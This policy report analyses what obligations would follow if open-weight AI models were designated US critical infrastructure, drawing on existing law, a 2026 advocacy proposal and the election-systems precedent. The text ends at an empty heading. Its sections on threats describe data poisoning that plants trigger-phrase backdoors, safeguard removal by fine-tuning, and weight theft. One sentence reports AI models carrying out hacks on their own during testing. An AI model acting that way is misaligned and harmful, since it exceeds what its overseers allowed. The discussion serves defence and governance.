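# What obligations would follow if open-weight AI models were designated critical infrastructure

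## What designation means and what an open-weight model is

Critical infrastructure is the government term for systems and assets whose incapacity or destruction would gravely harm a country's security, economy, public health or safety. Examples include power grids, drinking water, hospitals and banks. Designation is the official act of placing a sector, company or system in this category. It usually brings the operator, the organisation that owns or runs the system and is responsible for it, into closer contact with the state. Other laws may then require the operator to report attacks or meet security standards.

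An open-weight AI model is one whose developer, the organisation that trained it, has published its weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them, run the model and alter it. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (August 2026) reported a call for the United States to designate AI as critical infrastructure. No government appears to have designated open-weight models so far, so what designation would require of them has to be inferred from existing law and from other sectors. The inference is awkward because lawmakers wrote most of that law for operators who control what they operate.

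### The statutory definition and the sixteen sectors

The US definition comes from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Under 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), critical infrastructure consists of "physical or virtual" systems and assets that the country depends on so heavily that their incapacity or destruction would be "debilitating" for its security, its economy, or the health or safety of the public. The word "virtual" leaves room for software, and so presumably for a file of model weights. But the test is how badly the country would suffer if it lost the asset, so harm the asset does while working properly does not count.

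This way of thinking has a military origin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), American and British theorists speculated between the world wars that bombing an enemy's industry might win a war with relatively few resources. Allied planners spent much of the Second World War looking for the few systems whose destruction would cripple the Axis economy, but had persistent trouble finding them. In the late 1990s, US policymakers carried out much the same exercise for their own country.

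Identifying the truly critical assets has remained difficult because the definition contains no threshold. The Department of Homeland Security's asset database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress ordered a separate priority list in 2007, which held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Officials trying to designate AI models would face the same problem, because Hugging Face, the best-known website for distributing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025.

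The president decides which parts of the economy count as critical infrastructure sectors. The current list is in President Biden's April 2024 directive, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22). It names sixteen sectors: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater. Each sector has at least one lead federal agency, such as the Treasury for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten sectors through the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also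 coordinates the protection of all sixteen.

Sectors are loosely defined, and companies mostly decide for themselves whether they belong to one. The information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers, so an AI developer could arguably count itself a member today. New sectors are rarely added. In 2021 the department considered adding space and the bioeconomy but formally recommended neither, and bills introduced in two successive Congresses to add space have not changed the list.

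### Designating a single company

The US government can also single out individual companies. In section 9 of a February 2013 executive order, President Obama told the Secretary of Homeland Security to list the infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The order barred the Secretary from listing commercial information technology products, which would plausibly have kept an AI model off this "Section 9 list".

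NSM-22 replaced that list with one of "systemically important entities", organisations that own, operate or otherwise control critical infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant, cascading harm. CISA draws up the list but does not publish it. The new definition does not exclude technology products, and it is slightly wider than the statute's because it covers malfunction as well as loss. But it covers only organisations that own, operate or control the infrastructure, and the drafters had little reason to consider whether a developer still controls a model that strangers have copied many thousands of times. The memorandum may not last. President Trump ordered a review of it in March 2025, and a year later no replacement had appeared.

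The European Union does this differently, through two directives of December 2022. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, each member state identifies individual "critical entities" in eleven sectors and notifies them. Under the NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity, a company generally becomes an "essential" or "important" entity by working in a listed sector and exceeding a certain size, without a separate decision. A company identified as critical is also essential under NIS2. The directives also set out the duties that come with these categories, so the entities must generally assess their risks, take protective measures and report incidents.

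### Where the duties come from

In the United States, members of a critical infrastructure sector are invited to cooperate with the government, in partnerships that the Congressional Research Service describes as generally non-regulatory. Binding duties come from separate statutes and from regulators whose powers often don't depend on the designation.

Until July 2023, CISA enforced security standards at chemical facilities to keep terrorists from exploiting them. Congress then let the programme lapse. Chemicals remained a designated sector, and NSM-22 listed them again nine months later, but CISA could now only encourage plants to keep their security measures in place. Nuclear power operators, by contrast, face extensive safety and reporting rules, many of which go back to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nearly two decades before President Clinton's 1998 directive on protecting critical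 infrastructure.

In NSM-22, the Biden administration gave agencies 270 days to review their powers to enforce minimum security requirements and to identify the most critical powers they lacked. It also told regulators to consider the list of systemically important entities "where appropriate". Designation therefore mainly signals to other authorities which companies to watch, help or regulate.

The duties that these other laws impose, or that operators accept voluntarily, fall into three groups:

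- **Reporting.** The operator tells an authority about an attack or a failure, usually within a fixed time. The broadest US example is CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022.
- **Security and resilience standards.** The operator takes prescribed steps to keep attackers out and to keep the service running, or to restore it quickly after a failure.
- **Partnership with government.** The operator exchanges threat information with officials, joins a sector council or accepts free help from CISA such as vulnerability scanning. In the United States it may usually decline.

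Partnership with the government has become a less reliable incentive. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework that let companies and officials confer in confidence, and in early 2026 it was still working on a replacement.

### What a developer publishes, and what it gives up

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) separates an advanced model into training data, code and weights, and points out that many supposedly open releases consist of the weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can therefore run and change it but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

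The weights usually come with a licence and a model card, a document that describes the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21% had an acceptable-use policy. More than 60% carried permissive open-source licences, which give everyone broad rights to use, modify and pass on the model and leave hardly any legal room to forbid particular uses.

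Someone who has downloaded the files can run the model on private hardware, with no account or internet connection, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. The downloader can also train the model further to produce a fine-tuned version, for example one better at reading maintenance logs. Further training can also remove safeguards at little cost. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

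A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can close an abuser's account or correct the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from its own page and publish a better version, but other people keep their old copies and can upload them again. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Users allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite terms that prohibited it, and Chae and colleagues note that developers often have no practical means of detecting such use, let alone stopping it.

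Several other parties may be involved between the developer and the person affected by a model's output. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes the files. An inference provider runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. A deployer builds the model into its own product or operations, and a user works with the result. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and people who post fine-tuned versions become developers of a sort. Often the licence is the only legal tie between these parties and the original developer, and many of them have probably never read it.

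Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a matter of months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match earlier closed-model scores and Amazon Ergo took 177. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in hacking and other cyber skills, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of half a year earlier.

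### Protecting a model and protecting people from it

Cybersecurity specialists commonly divide what they protect into confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (freedom from tampering) and availability (working when needed). The developer of an open-weight model deliberately gives up the confidentiality of the weights on release. Integrity still matters, because an attacker could post a doctored copy under a trusted name or hide a harmful behaviour in a popular fine-tuned version. An attack on availability might take down a hub or an inference provider, but it could hardly destroy every copy of a popular model. Engineers add redundancy so that no single component is critical. By that standard a widely copied model is highly resilient, so it would be hard to show that the country could lose it. It is easier to argue that the services built on the model are critical.

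All of these are questions of infrastructure protection, which guards an asset from attackers. Misuse policy aims to stop people from deliberately using a model to harm others. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with officials, researchers and representatives of five sectors, similarly separates the failures and weaknesses of AI systems inside infrastructure from the malicious use of AI against it. A single utility could face both problems. Its software might fail because someone had tampered with the model it relies on, and a criminal might plan an intrusion with a private, intact copy of the same model.

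Protecting a model and limiting its misuse require different measures. Access controls, server monitoring and backups protect a model and the services that depend on it. To limit misuse, a developer would have to test for dangerous abilities before release, build safeguards that survive further training, or restrict who receives the weights. Extra copies help protect the model and those services but arguably make misuse harder to limit.

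Critical infrastructure policy deals mostly with protecting the infrastructure itself. US sentencing guidelines, for instance, provide for harsher punishment of hackers who disrupt it. The lapsed chemical programme also addressed misuse, since one reason to regulate chemical sites is that terrorists could steal the contents to make explosives. Site security served both aims, because keeping intruders out protected the plant and kept the chemicals from people who would use them to harm others. Security duties borrowed from the chemical industry would not keep a model's weights from such people once the developer had published them.

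### The example release

A fictional case helps show who would bear each duty. Suppose that in 2026 a US company of 300 people trains a model and posts the weights on a public hub. Ten inference providers offer the model to their customers, people download it 500,000 times, and a supplier builds it into software that a water utility uses. This report refers to this case as the example release.

The utility already belongs to a designated sector, whether or not AI is designated, and the developer could arguably place itself in the information technology sector. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a bank, where a faulty model might trigger a needless fraud alert, with a power or water company, where the failure of AI-run controls could cut off customers' electricity or water. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in the systems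 that control physical infrastructure. Two years later, *Load-Bearing* describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid.

The developer in the example may never have heard of the utility. It knows the download count, but that is a poor measure of how widely the model is used, because one download can be copied to a thousand servers and the count leaves out copies that people share with each other.

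## The 2026 proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

The call for designation that Johnson reported comes from *The Invisible Backbone*, a 20-page paper that the non-profit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published on 20 August 2026. In it, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov ask the president to add AI to the sixteen existing sectors through a new national security memorandum. The paper does not discuss open-weight models, but its definition of the sector includes model weights, with no exception for weights a developer has already released. Some of its reasons for protecting AI apply fully to open-weight models, while others only make sense if the weights are secret.

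### Who would belong to the sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. The definition covers model development (including weights, evaluation and specialised software), computing facilities such as data centres, chip design and manufacture, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Power and communications infrastructure also counts if its owner built it specifically for AI.

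In the example release, the developer and the ten inference providers clearly belong to this sector. The hub probably does too, as a delivery platform. The software supplier and the water utility probably don't, because AI is not their main business. The weights are harder to place because the definition, read literally, covers every copy, including one on a student's laptop, which can hardly be the intent.

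The group's second step might narrow the range of systems covered. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, their intended uses, the sector that deploys them and their potential effect on health, safety and security. Open-weight models would be awkward to classify this way because a developer can state an intended use, but the people who download the model decide what to do with it. If officials relied mainly on how advanced a system is, they might leave out open-weight models altogether, since these trail the best closed models by some months.

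### What designation would bring

The table lists the group's main proposals. The last column is inference, because Kelly and Maksimov do not consider a case like the example release.

| Measure | What the group proposes | Likely effect on the example release |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | One federal agency coordinates the government's work with the AI industry | The developer, hub and providers gain a federal contact |
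| Incident reporting | AI companies report cyber incidents under CIRCIA | The developer can report attacks on its own systems but cannot see attacks on other people's copies |
| Systemically important entities | The government identifies the AI companies that should come first for help and security standards | A large hub seems a likelier candidate than a developer with 300 staff |
| Security standards | The lead agency draws up standards with other agencies and companies; Congress backs enforceable ones | The standards can protect the training process and the providers' servers, but not downloaded copies |
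| Intelligence sharing | Intelligence agencies assess risks to the sector and share their findings where the law allows | Officials could warn the developer about an attempt to tamper with its training data |
| Defense Production Act | The lead agency coordinates use of this law, under which the president can direct private industry for national defence | Little, because copying a file takes no scarce materials, although running the model takes chips |

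The president could order only some of this without Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation treats security baselines as a separate recommendation, aimed mainly at data centres. CISA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would publish updated guidance. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of data centres and then develop enforceable standards with AI companies. For an open-weight model, such standards matter most before release, when an intruder could still alter the weights that everyone will later download.

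Companies might care more about the support that comes with designation. According to Johnson, it gives them access to incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. A developer with 300 staff presumably needs these more than OpenAI does.

The exchange of information has critics. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who expect designation to serve largely to increase surveillance of people who oppose AI. The threats that Kelly and Maksimov describe come mostly from hostile states and hackers. But the concern still applies to open-weight models. Although the developer would have little to pass on, the hub can see which accounts downloaded the model, and the inference providers can see what their customers ask.

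### Which threats remain after publication

Much of the case for designation is about keeping models secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that attackers could steal weights that cost billions of dollars to develop, then use them or build a competing model. Attackers can also copy a model through distillation, which means sending it large numbers of queries and training a new model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading US systems. Neither threat applies once a model's weights are published, because anyone can download them. Publication also removes most of the concern about spies who infer secrets from a data centre's sound or power use, although inference providers still have customer data and encryption keys to protect.

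Threats to hardware and power also apply to open-weight models, but less strongly. Kelly and Maksimov describe Chinese export restrictions on the metals gallium and germanium, lightly guarded electrical substations, and the small number of exchange points through which most data centre traffic passes. Export restrictions, or an attack on the substations or exchange points, could slow the training of new models or cut off an inference provider. Customers of a closed model would have to wait for its owner to restore the service, while users of an open-weight model could move to another provider or, if they had enough chips, run it themselves.

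An attacker can poison training data by planting doctored examples that teach a model to misbehave, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. The flaw is then part of the weights, so every copy of them has it. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that such damage is hard to notice, because a generative model's answers vary anyway and a compromised model may seem to work well. A review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military also found that people become less vigilant when a machine advises them. Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine them, which should help, but few developers also release the training data.

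The paper's most vivid example of such spread is an attack on ordinary software. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. Amazon issued a security update, but the developer of an open-weight model could not update old copies in the same way.

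Dependence on a few models also remains a concern. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many important decisions rely on the same model, so that they can all go wrong together. The number of models on Hugging Face may offer less protection against this than it seems to, because many of them are presumably fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of originals, and a flaw in an original may persist through fine-tuning.

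### CISA's criteria, applied to open-weight models alone

CISA's test for a new sector appears in a review that Congress ordered and the Department of Homeland Security (2023) sent to the president. The test has five questions, which Americans for Responsible Innovation reduces to four criteria by merging the first two. Officials should recommend designation if every answer is yes, although the department describes the process as a deliberation and not "a fixed algorithm". Kelly and Maksimov apply the criteria to AI as a whole and conclude that it meets them. The result is less clear for open-weight models alone.

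A sector must first be a logical collection of assets, systems or networks that provides common functions to the economy, government or society. AI as a whole plausibly meets this test. Open-weight models fit the definition less well because they share a method of distribution more than a function. The water utility's supplier could replace the example model with a closed one, and the software would do the same job. The department's review also allows for new subsectors, so officials could place open-weight models inside a wider AI or information technology sector.

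The second criterion, that disruption could have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety, is the hardest to judge. If an attacker wiped the developer's servers and deleted its page on the hub, the inference providers would go on running their copies, the supplier's software would still work, and the water utility would probably notice nothing. The country would lose future versions of the model, but that harm would be slower. Taking down all ten providers would do more damage, though their customers could still find another. The possibility of an attack on the developer is therefore little reason to call the model critical.

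Now suppose the attacker poisoned the training data before release. The same flaw would be in 500,000 downloads, at ten providers and in the utility's software, and the attacker may be able to trigger it in many places at once. Whether this counts as disruption is debatable, because the statutory definition of critical infrastructure refers to "incapacity or destruction", and a model with a hidden flaw is neither incapacitated nor destroyed. NSM-22 covers malfunction, but only in its definition of systemically important entities.

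Officials could also answer yes because of what would happen after someone discovers the flaw. Everyone who relies on the model would have to withdraw or replace it quickly, which would be a disruption in the ordinary sense. The aviation and banking outages that Boguslaw mentions are a recent parallel, since they reportedly followed hasty patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found. In the example release, each holder would have to make the repair separately, and the developer would not know whom to warn.

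Whether the damage would be *debilitating* depends on how much essential work runs on a single open-weight model, and there is little evidence on this. Americans for Responsible Innovation shows that drug regulators, banks, grid operators and the military use AI, but it identifies no open-weight model that is indispensable to any of them. This could change. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical systems, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course when something fails.

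Open-weight models have a stronger case on the third criterion, which requires that existing rules and institutions not fully address the sector's risks. No US agency seems to be responsible for tracing copies of a flawed model or alerting the people who hold them. For this criterion, the department's review refers to risks "inherently associated with the potential sector", a phrase broad enough to include misuse. But misuse alone could not justify designation, because the sector would still have to pass the disruption test.

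The last criterion is that the main parties need a partnership beyond those they already have. Hubs, inference providers and the larger developers could use a place to exchange warnings about tampered models. They may not need designation to get one, because CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that CISA was planning an information-sharing centre for AI. Other parties would probably not join, including hobbyists who post fine-tuned versions and the Chinese companies that make Kimi and GLM. On all the criteria together, open-weight models would probably not qualify as a sector of their own, and could more plausibly be included in a wider one.

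### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list

The case for a space sector looked strong. CISA's 2021 review recommended that officials evaluate both space and the bioeconomy against the criteria. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a commission Congress had set up, called for a space sector, arguing that adversaries had already attacked space systems and that other sectors relied on them. The White House was unenthusiastic even before NSM-22. README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin* quotes the National Cyber Director, Chris Inglis, answering "I don't think so" when asked whether space would become the seventeenth sector.

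When President Biden kept the list of sectors unchanged in April 2024, senior officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough". The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack* instead attributes the decision to the Federal Senior Leadership Council, the interagency body that advises on sectors. The council works by consensus and, according to the article, could not agree on anything bold.

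Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI differs on both counts. It argues that no agency regulates AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that four of those risks have no parallel elsewhere: poisoned training data, stolen weights, distillation, and dependence on a few foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build). This reply is weaker for open-weight models, because two of the four risks, theft and distillation, don't apply to them. The objection to a space sector also seems to fit AI. Kelly and Maksimov stress how deeply AI is embedded in other sectors, and officials gave space's similar integration as their reason for rejecting a space sector.

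Two former officials who spoke to Johnson expect some form of designation but doubt it will go smoothly. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, thinks at least the most advanced models will one day count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within the information technology or telecommunications sectors. He predicts that agencies will fight over the lead role, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in AI policy, and he recalls that the effort to make space a sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". Maksimov prefers CISA for the role because it already coordinates across the government.

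Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government eventually to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators. But he warns against simply adding another sector, because the existing sixteen are "all over the place" in how they function. Neither man discussed open-weight models. Kolasky's examples are companies that own buildings or run their own models. Finding an owner would be harder still for a model with half a million copies.

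### Official positions and rival proposals

By early December 2026, there seems to have been no official response to the paper and no bill to create an AI sector. The closest thing to a government position came shortly before the paper, from CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he said that the things that make AI work, such as data centres and communications networks, "are probably critical", and described AI itself as derived from that infrastructure. He also said CISA was moving away from broad sectors towards the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm. On that view, a hub's servers might qualify, but a file of weights would not.

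Other proposals also focus mostly on physical assets. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls for maintaining continuity of computing power by protecting data centres. HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* argues that any list of systemically important infrastructure should take account of the companies AI depends on, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and the data centre operator Equinix.

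Members of Congress have pursued other measures. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* reported in June that Senator Mark Warner's bill would make CISA update the security plans of the existing sixteen sectors for threats such as AI-enabled hacking. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the administration in October for federal safety standards and independent testing of AI models. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats signalled in December that they wanted new security rules after AI models had carried out hacks on their own during testing, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. None of these proposals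 appears to single out open-weight models for designation.

The White House's National Security Science and Technology strategy of August 2026 names fifteen critical technology areas in which the United States intends to lead, a separate list from the critical infrastructure sectors. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that artificial intelligence and autonomy is one of the areas, with twelve subfields, but that the 24-page document never mentions open weights. This omission has no bearing on critical infrastructure status, since the list sets goals for technological leadership and places no duties on operators. It also may not reflect a settled judgement about open-weight AI, because the strategy describes its lists as not comprehensive and the White House still has to produce a separate plan for AI.

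## Election systems: designation as voluntary partnership

In January 2017 the United States designated election systems as critical infrastructure. The states and counties that ran them mostly did not want the designation, and it gave the federal government no power to regulate them. The federal government offered help that they could refuse, so elections are a good test of how much designation achieves without binding duties.

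### The designation and the objections

On 6 January 2017, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector in response to evidence that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. The *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017) lists polling places, storage facilities, vote-counting centres, voter registration databases and voting machines as part of that infrastructure. Johnson denied that the designation meant "a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion". Election officials would have priority for the department's cybersecurity help, but only if they asked for it.

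The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), which represents the states' chief election officials, passed a resolution against the designation that February. Its members argued that the Constitution leaves the running of elections largely to the states, that the department had no authority to interfere, and that it had not answered their questions. According to Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026), officials feared new mandates, reporting requirements and federal involvement in polling-place security. Christy McCormick, a member of the federal Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, objected to the designation's "vast" scope in *Statement by Commissioner Christy McCormick* (2017).

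NASS also disputed that the systems were critical. Officials keep redundant copies of voter registration databases in separate places, and the systems that display results do not determine the certified outcome. Much the same argument applies to an open-weight model with half a million copies. NASS's argument did not persuade the department, and President Trump's first Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, said he would uphold the designation. Redundancy therefore does not rule out designation, at least when officials consider the function vital enough. Supporters of designating open-weight models would still have to name a function as vital as voting.

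### What election offices received

The department helped set up two councils, one for government officials and one for the companies that supply election technology. It also funded the EI-ISAC, an information-sharing centre run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Membership was free and included threat intelligence, monitoring and help after an attack. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, offered vulnerability scans, security assessments and practice exercises. Senior state officials could obtain security clearances to attend classified briefings.

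The designation did not give the Department of Homeland Security regulatory authority over election infrastructure, although the department was the subsector's lead agency (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The Help America Vote Act also bars the Election Assistance Commission from issuing regulations relevant to the designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure*.

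This restraint seems to have won officials over. Matt Crane, a Colorado county clerk at the time of the designation, told Votebeat that he had worried about federal overreach until CISA's leaders drew "clear lines in the sand". He later worked for the agency as a contractor, helping counties use its services. By late 2018 all fifty states had joined the EI-ISAC.

Take-up was much less even among local offices. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted the services that CISA had provided in 2018 and 2019 in GAO's *Election Security* (2020):

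| Free service | States | Local jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scanning of internet-facing systems | 40 | 161 |
| Assessment of network vulnerabilities | 26 | 20 |
| Remote testing of internet-facing systems | 4 | 44 |
| Assessment of susceptibility to malicious emails | 10 | 5 |
| Educational posters | 19 | 1,202 |

The United States has roughly 10,000 local election jurisdictions, so the scanning reached fewer than 2% of them. More joined the information-sharing centre, which had 2,267 local members in November 2019, up from 1,384 in 2018. In July 2022 StateScoop's *The Election Infrastructure-ISAC wants to 'reintroduce' itself* put total membership above 3,400. Use of the more demanding services also seems to have grown. In *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, Norden (2026) told a Democratic forum in the House that CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity and 1,300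 physical security assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024.

Evidence on whether all this made elections safer is thin. Officials in seven of the eight states that GAO contacted were very satisfied with CISA's work, but GAO warned that the eight states did not represent the whole country, and satisfaction does not show that the help prevented any intrusions. Reviews of the 2018 election also found that CISA had not always tailored its services to small offices, and that its classified briefings did not always include advice officials could act on or come with an unclassified version. As a result, an official with a clearance could learn of a threat but struggle to explain it to the technicians who had to deal with it.

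### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration cut about 1,000 jobs at CISA. It also cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which helped election officials, according to Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026). CISA said the cuts were needed to focus on "mission critical areas". The EI-ISAC began charging for membership, and by June 2026 it had less than 20% of its former members, as Parks (2026) reported in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*. The cuts apparently left election systems' designation as critical infrastructure in place.

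States and private vendors replaced some of the help. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testing of its systems, and Georgia relies largely on its own emergency management agency. But in a 2026 survey that Norden cites, only 6% of local officials thought the state and local response had fully made up for the loss. CISA published an election security plan 40 days before the November 2026 midterms, too late for many officials. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agency was expected to be largely absent on election day.

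Trust in CISA also fell. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had stopped sharing some sensitive information with the agency. After hackers broke into an Arizona candidate website in June 2025, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes delayed telling CISA because he had lost confidence in it. Crane, who had once promoted CISA's services, told Parks that he now discourages counties from sharing data with the federal government.

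### How partnership works in law

A sector's lead agency is formally called its sector risk management agency. Since 2021, a statute has set out the agency's tasks, which include assessing the sector's risks, coordinating with its companies, passing on threat information and supporting incident response. None of these tasks gives the agency power to issue orders.

Companies are reluctant to tell officials about their weaknesses if competitors, journalists or regulators might then obtain the information. Congress addressed this in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which underlies the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme. If a company voluntarily submits information and asks for protection, and the department accepts the submission, officials cannot release it under freedom-of-information laws. Provided the company acted in good faith, neither regulators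 nor private litigants can use the submission directly in a civil case without its consent, though a regulator who learns the same facts in another way may still use them. To qualify, the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure and be "not customarily in the public domain". Designation would help an AI company show that its information meets the first condition.

A second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, does not depend on designation, so developers of open-weight models can use it today. It covers companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack, or defences against one, with the government or with each other. According to Inside Privacy, it limits their liability for sharing, exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privileges.

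The 2015 law may lapse, however. It was due to expire on 30 January 2026, but Congress extended it to 30 September and then, in a stopgap funding bill, to 11 December. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (Defense One, 2026) attributes much of the delay in renewing it to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and has resisted simple extensions. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that about three dozen business groups asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the groups hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

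Sector councils need a different legal protection, an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, keep public records and balance their membership. From 2006 the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave the councils this exemption. The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025, and representatives of some industries said their sectors then stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with officials.

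On 1 July 2026 the department published notice of a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It restores the exemption and allows councils for single sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. It runs for two years at a time. Smart Cities Dive reported complaints that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Industry councils used to choose their own members, but CISA now approves them. Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official who warned against simply adding another sector, told CyberScoop that membership should not depend on an agency's or administration's favor (*DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*).

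### Who would speak for the example release

Election officials were easy to find because every state has someone in charge of elections, and NASS could speak for most of them. The example release involves a developer, a hub, ten inference providers, the supplier of the water utility's software and an unknown number of people who have posted fine-tuned versions. The developer knows most about how it trained the model, but it cannot commit anyone else to act. The hub and the providers would probably be more useful on a council, because they can withdraw a doctored copy or replace a faulty one for their own customers.

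Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA could appoint all of these companies. The department wants councils to include members of different sizes, so a developer with 300 staff could sit beside much larger firms. A new AI sector might not be necessary. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggests AI threats as a possible subject for a cross-sector council. Hobbyists who post fine-tuned versions would be hard to represent on either kind of council, since they have no trade association and may not use their real names.

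### Confidential warnings about a public model

Confidential sharing is more useful before a model's release than after it. Most developers of open-weight models train them in private and then publish the weights. Until then, they could confidentially tell CISA about an intrusion into their network, a suspicious batch of training data or a weakness in the unreleased model, under either the PCII programme or the 2015 law. Published weights could hardly qualify for PCII protection, because anyone can download them, but an unpublished finding about a hidden flaw in them might.

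If officials learned that an attacker had planted a trigger phrase in the example release, they could tell the developer in confidence, and the developer could train a corrected version. But the holders of existing copies would know to replace them only if someone made the problem public, and an attacker would then read the same notice. A classified warning would be even worse, because the developer could not explain it to the providers. Election officials with clearances had the same difficulty explaining classified warnings to their own technicians.

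### Reaching 500,000 unknown downloaders

Reaching every recipient is hard even in elections, where the recipients are public offices. Marci Andino, who runs the EI-ISAC, told Parks that the centre struggles to tell thousands of jurisdictions that it still exists, or that some of them can join for free because their state has bought a membership. The developer of the example release would have more difficulty, because it has no list of its users.

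A warning would have to go out through several channels. The developer could telephone the ten providers. The hub could put a notice on the model's page and, if it required people to log in, email the accounts that had downloaded the model. Many hubs allow anonymous downloads, though, and some of the 500,000 downloads will come from automated systems fetching the same file repeatedly. CISA could issue a public alert, which would reach professional security teams more reliably than hobbyists. None of these measures would reach a copy that someone had renamed and passed on privately.

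WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, could pass on an alert to the water utility whether or not AI was designated. The alert would help only if the utility knew which model its supplier had built into the software. A council could usefully ask suppliers to tell their customers which model they use, without having to trace every download.

### Services that would still help

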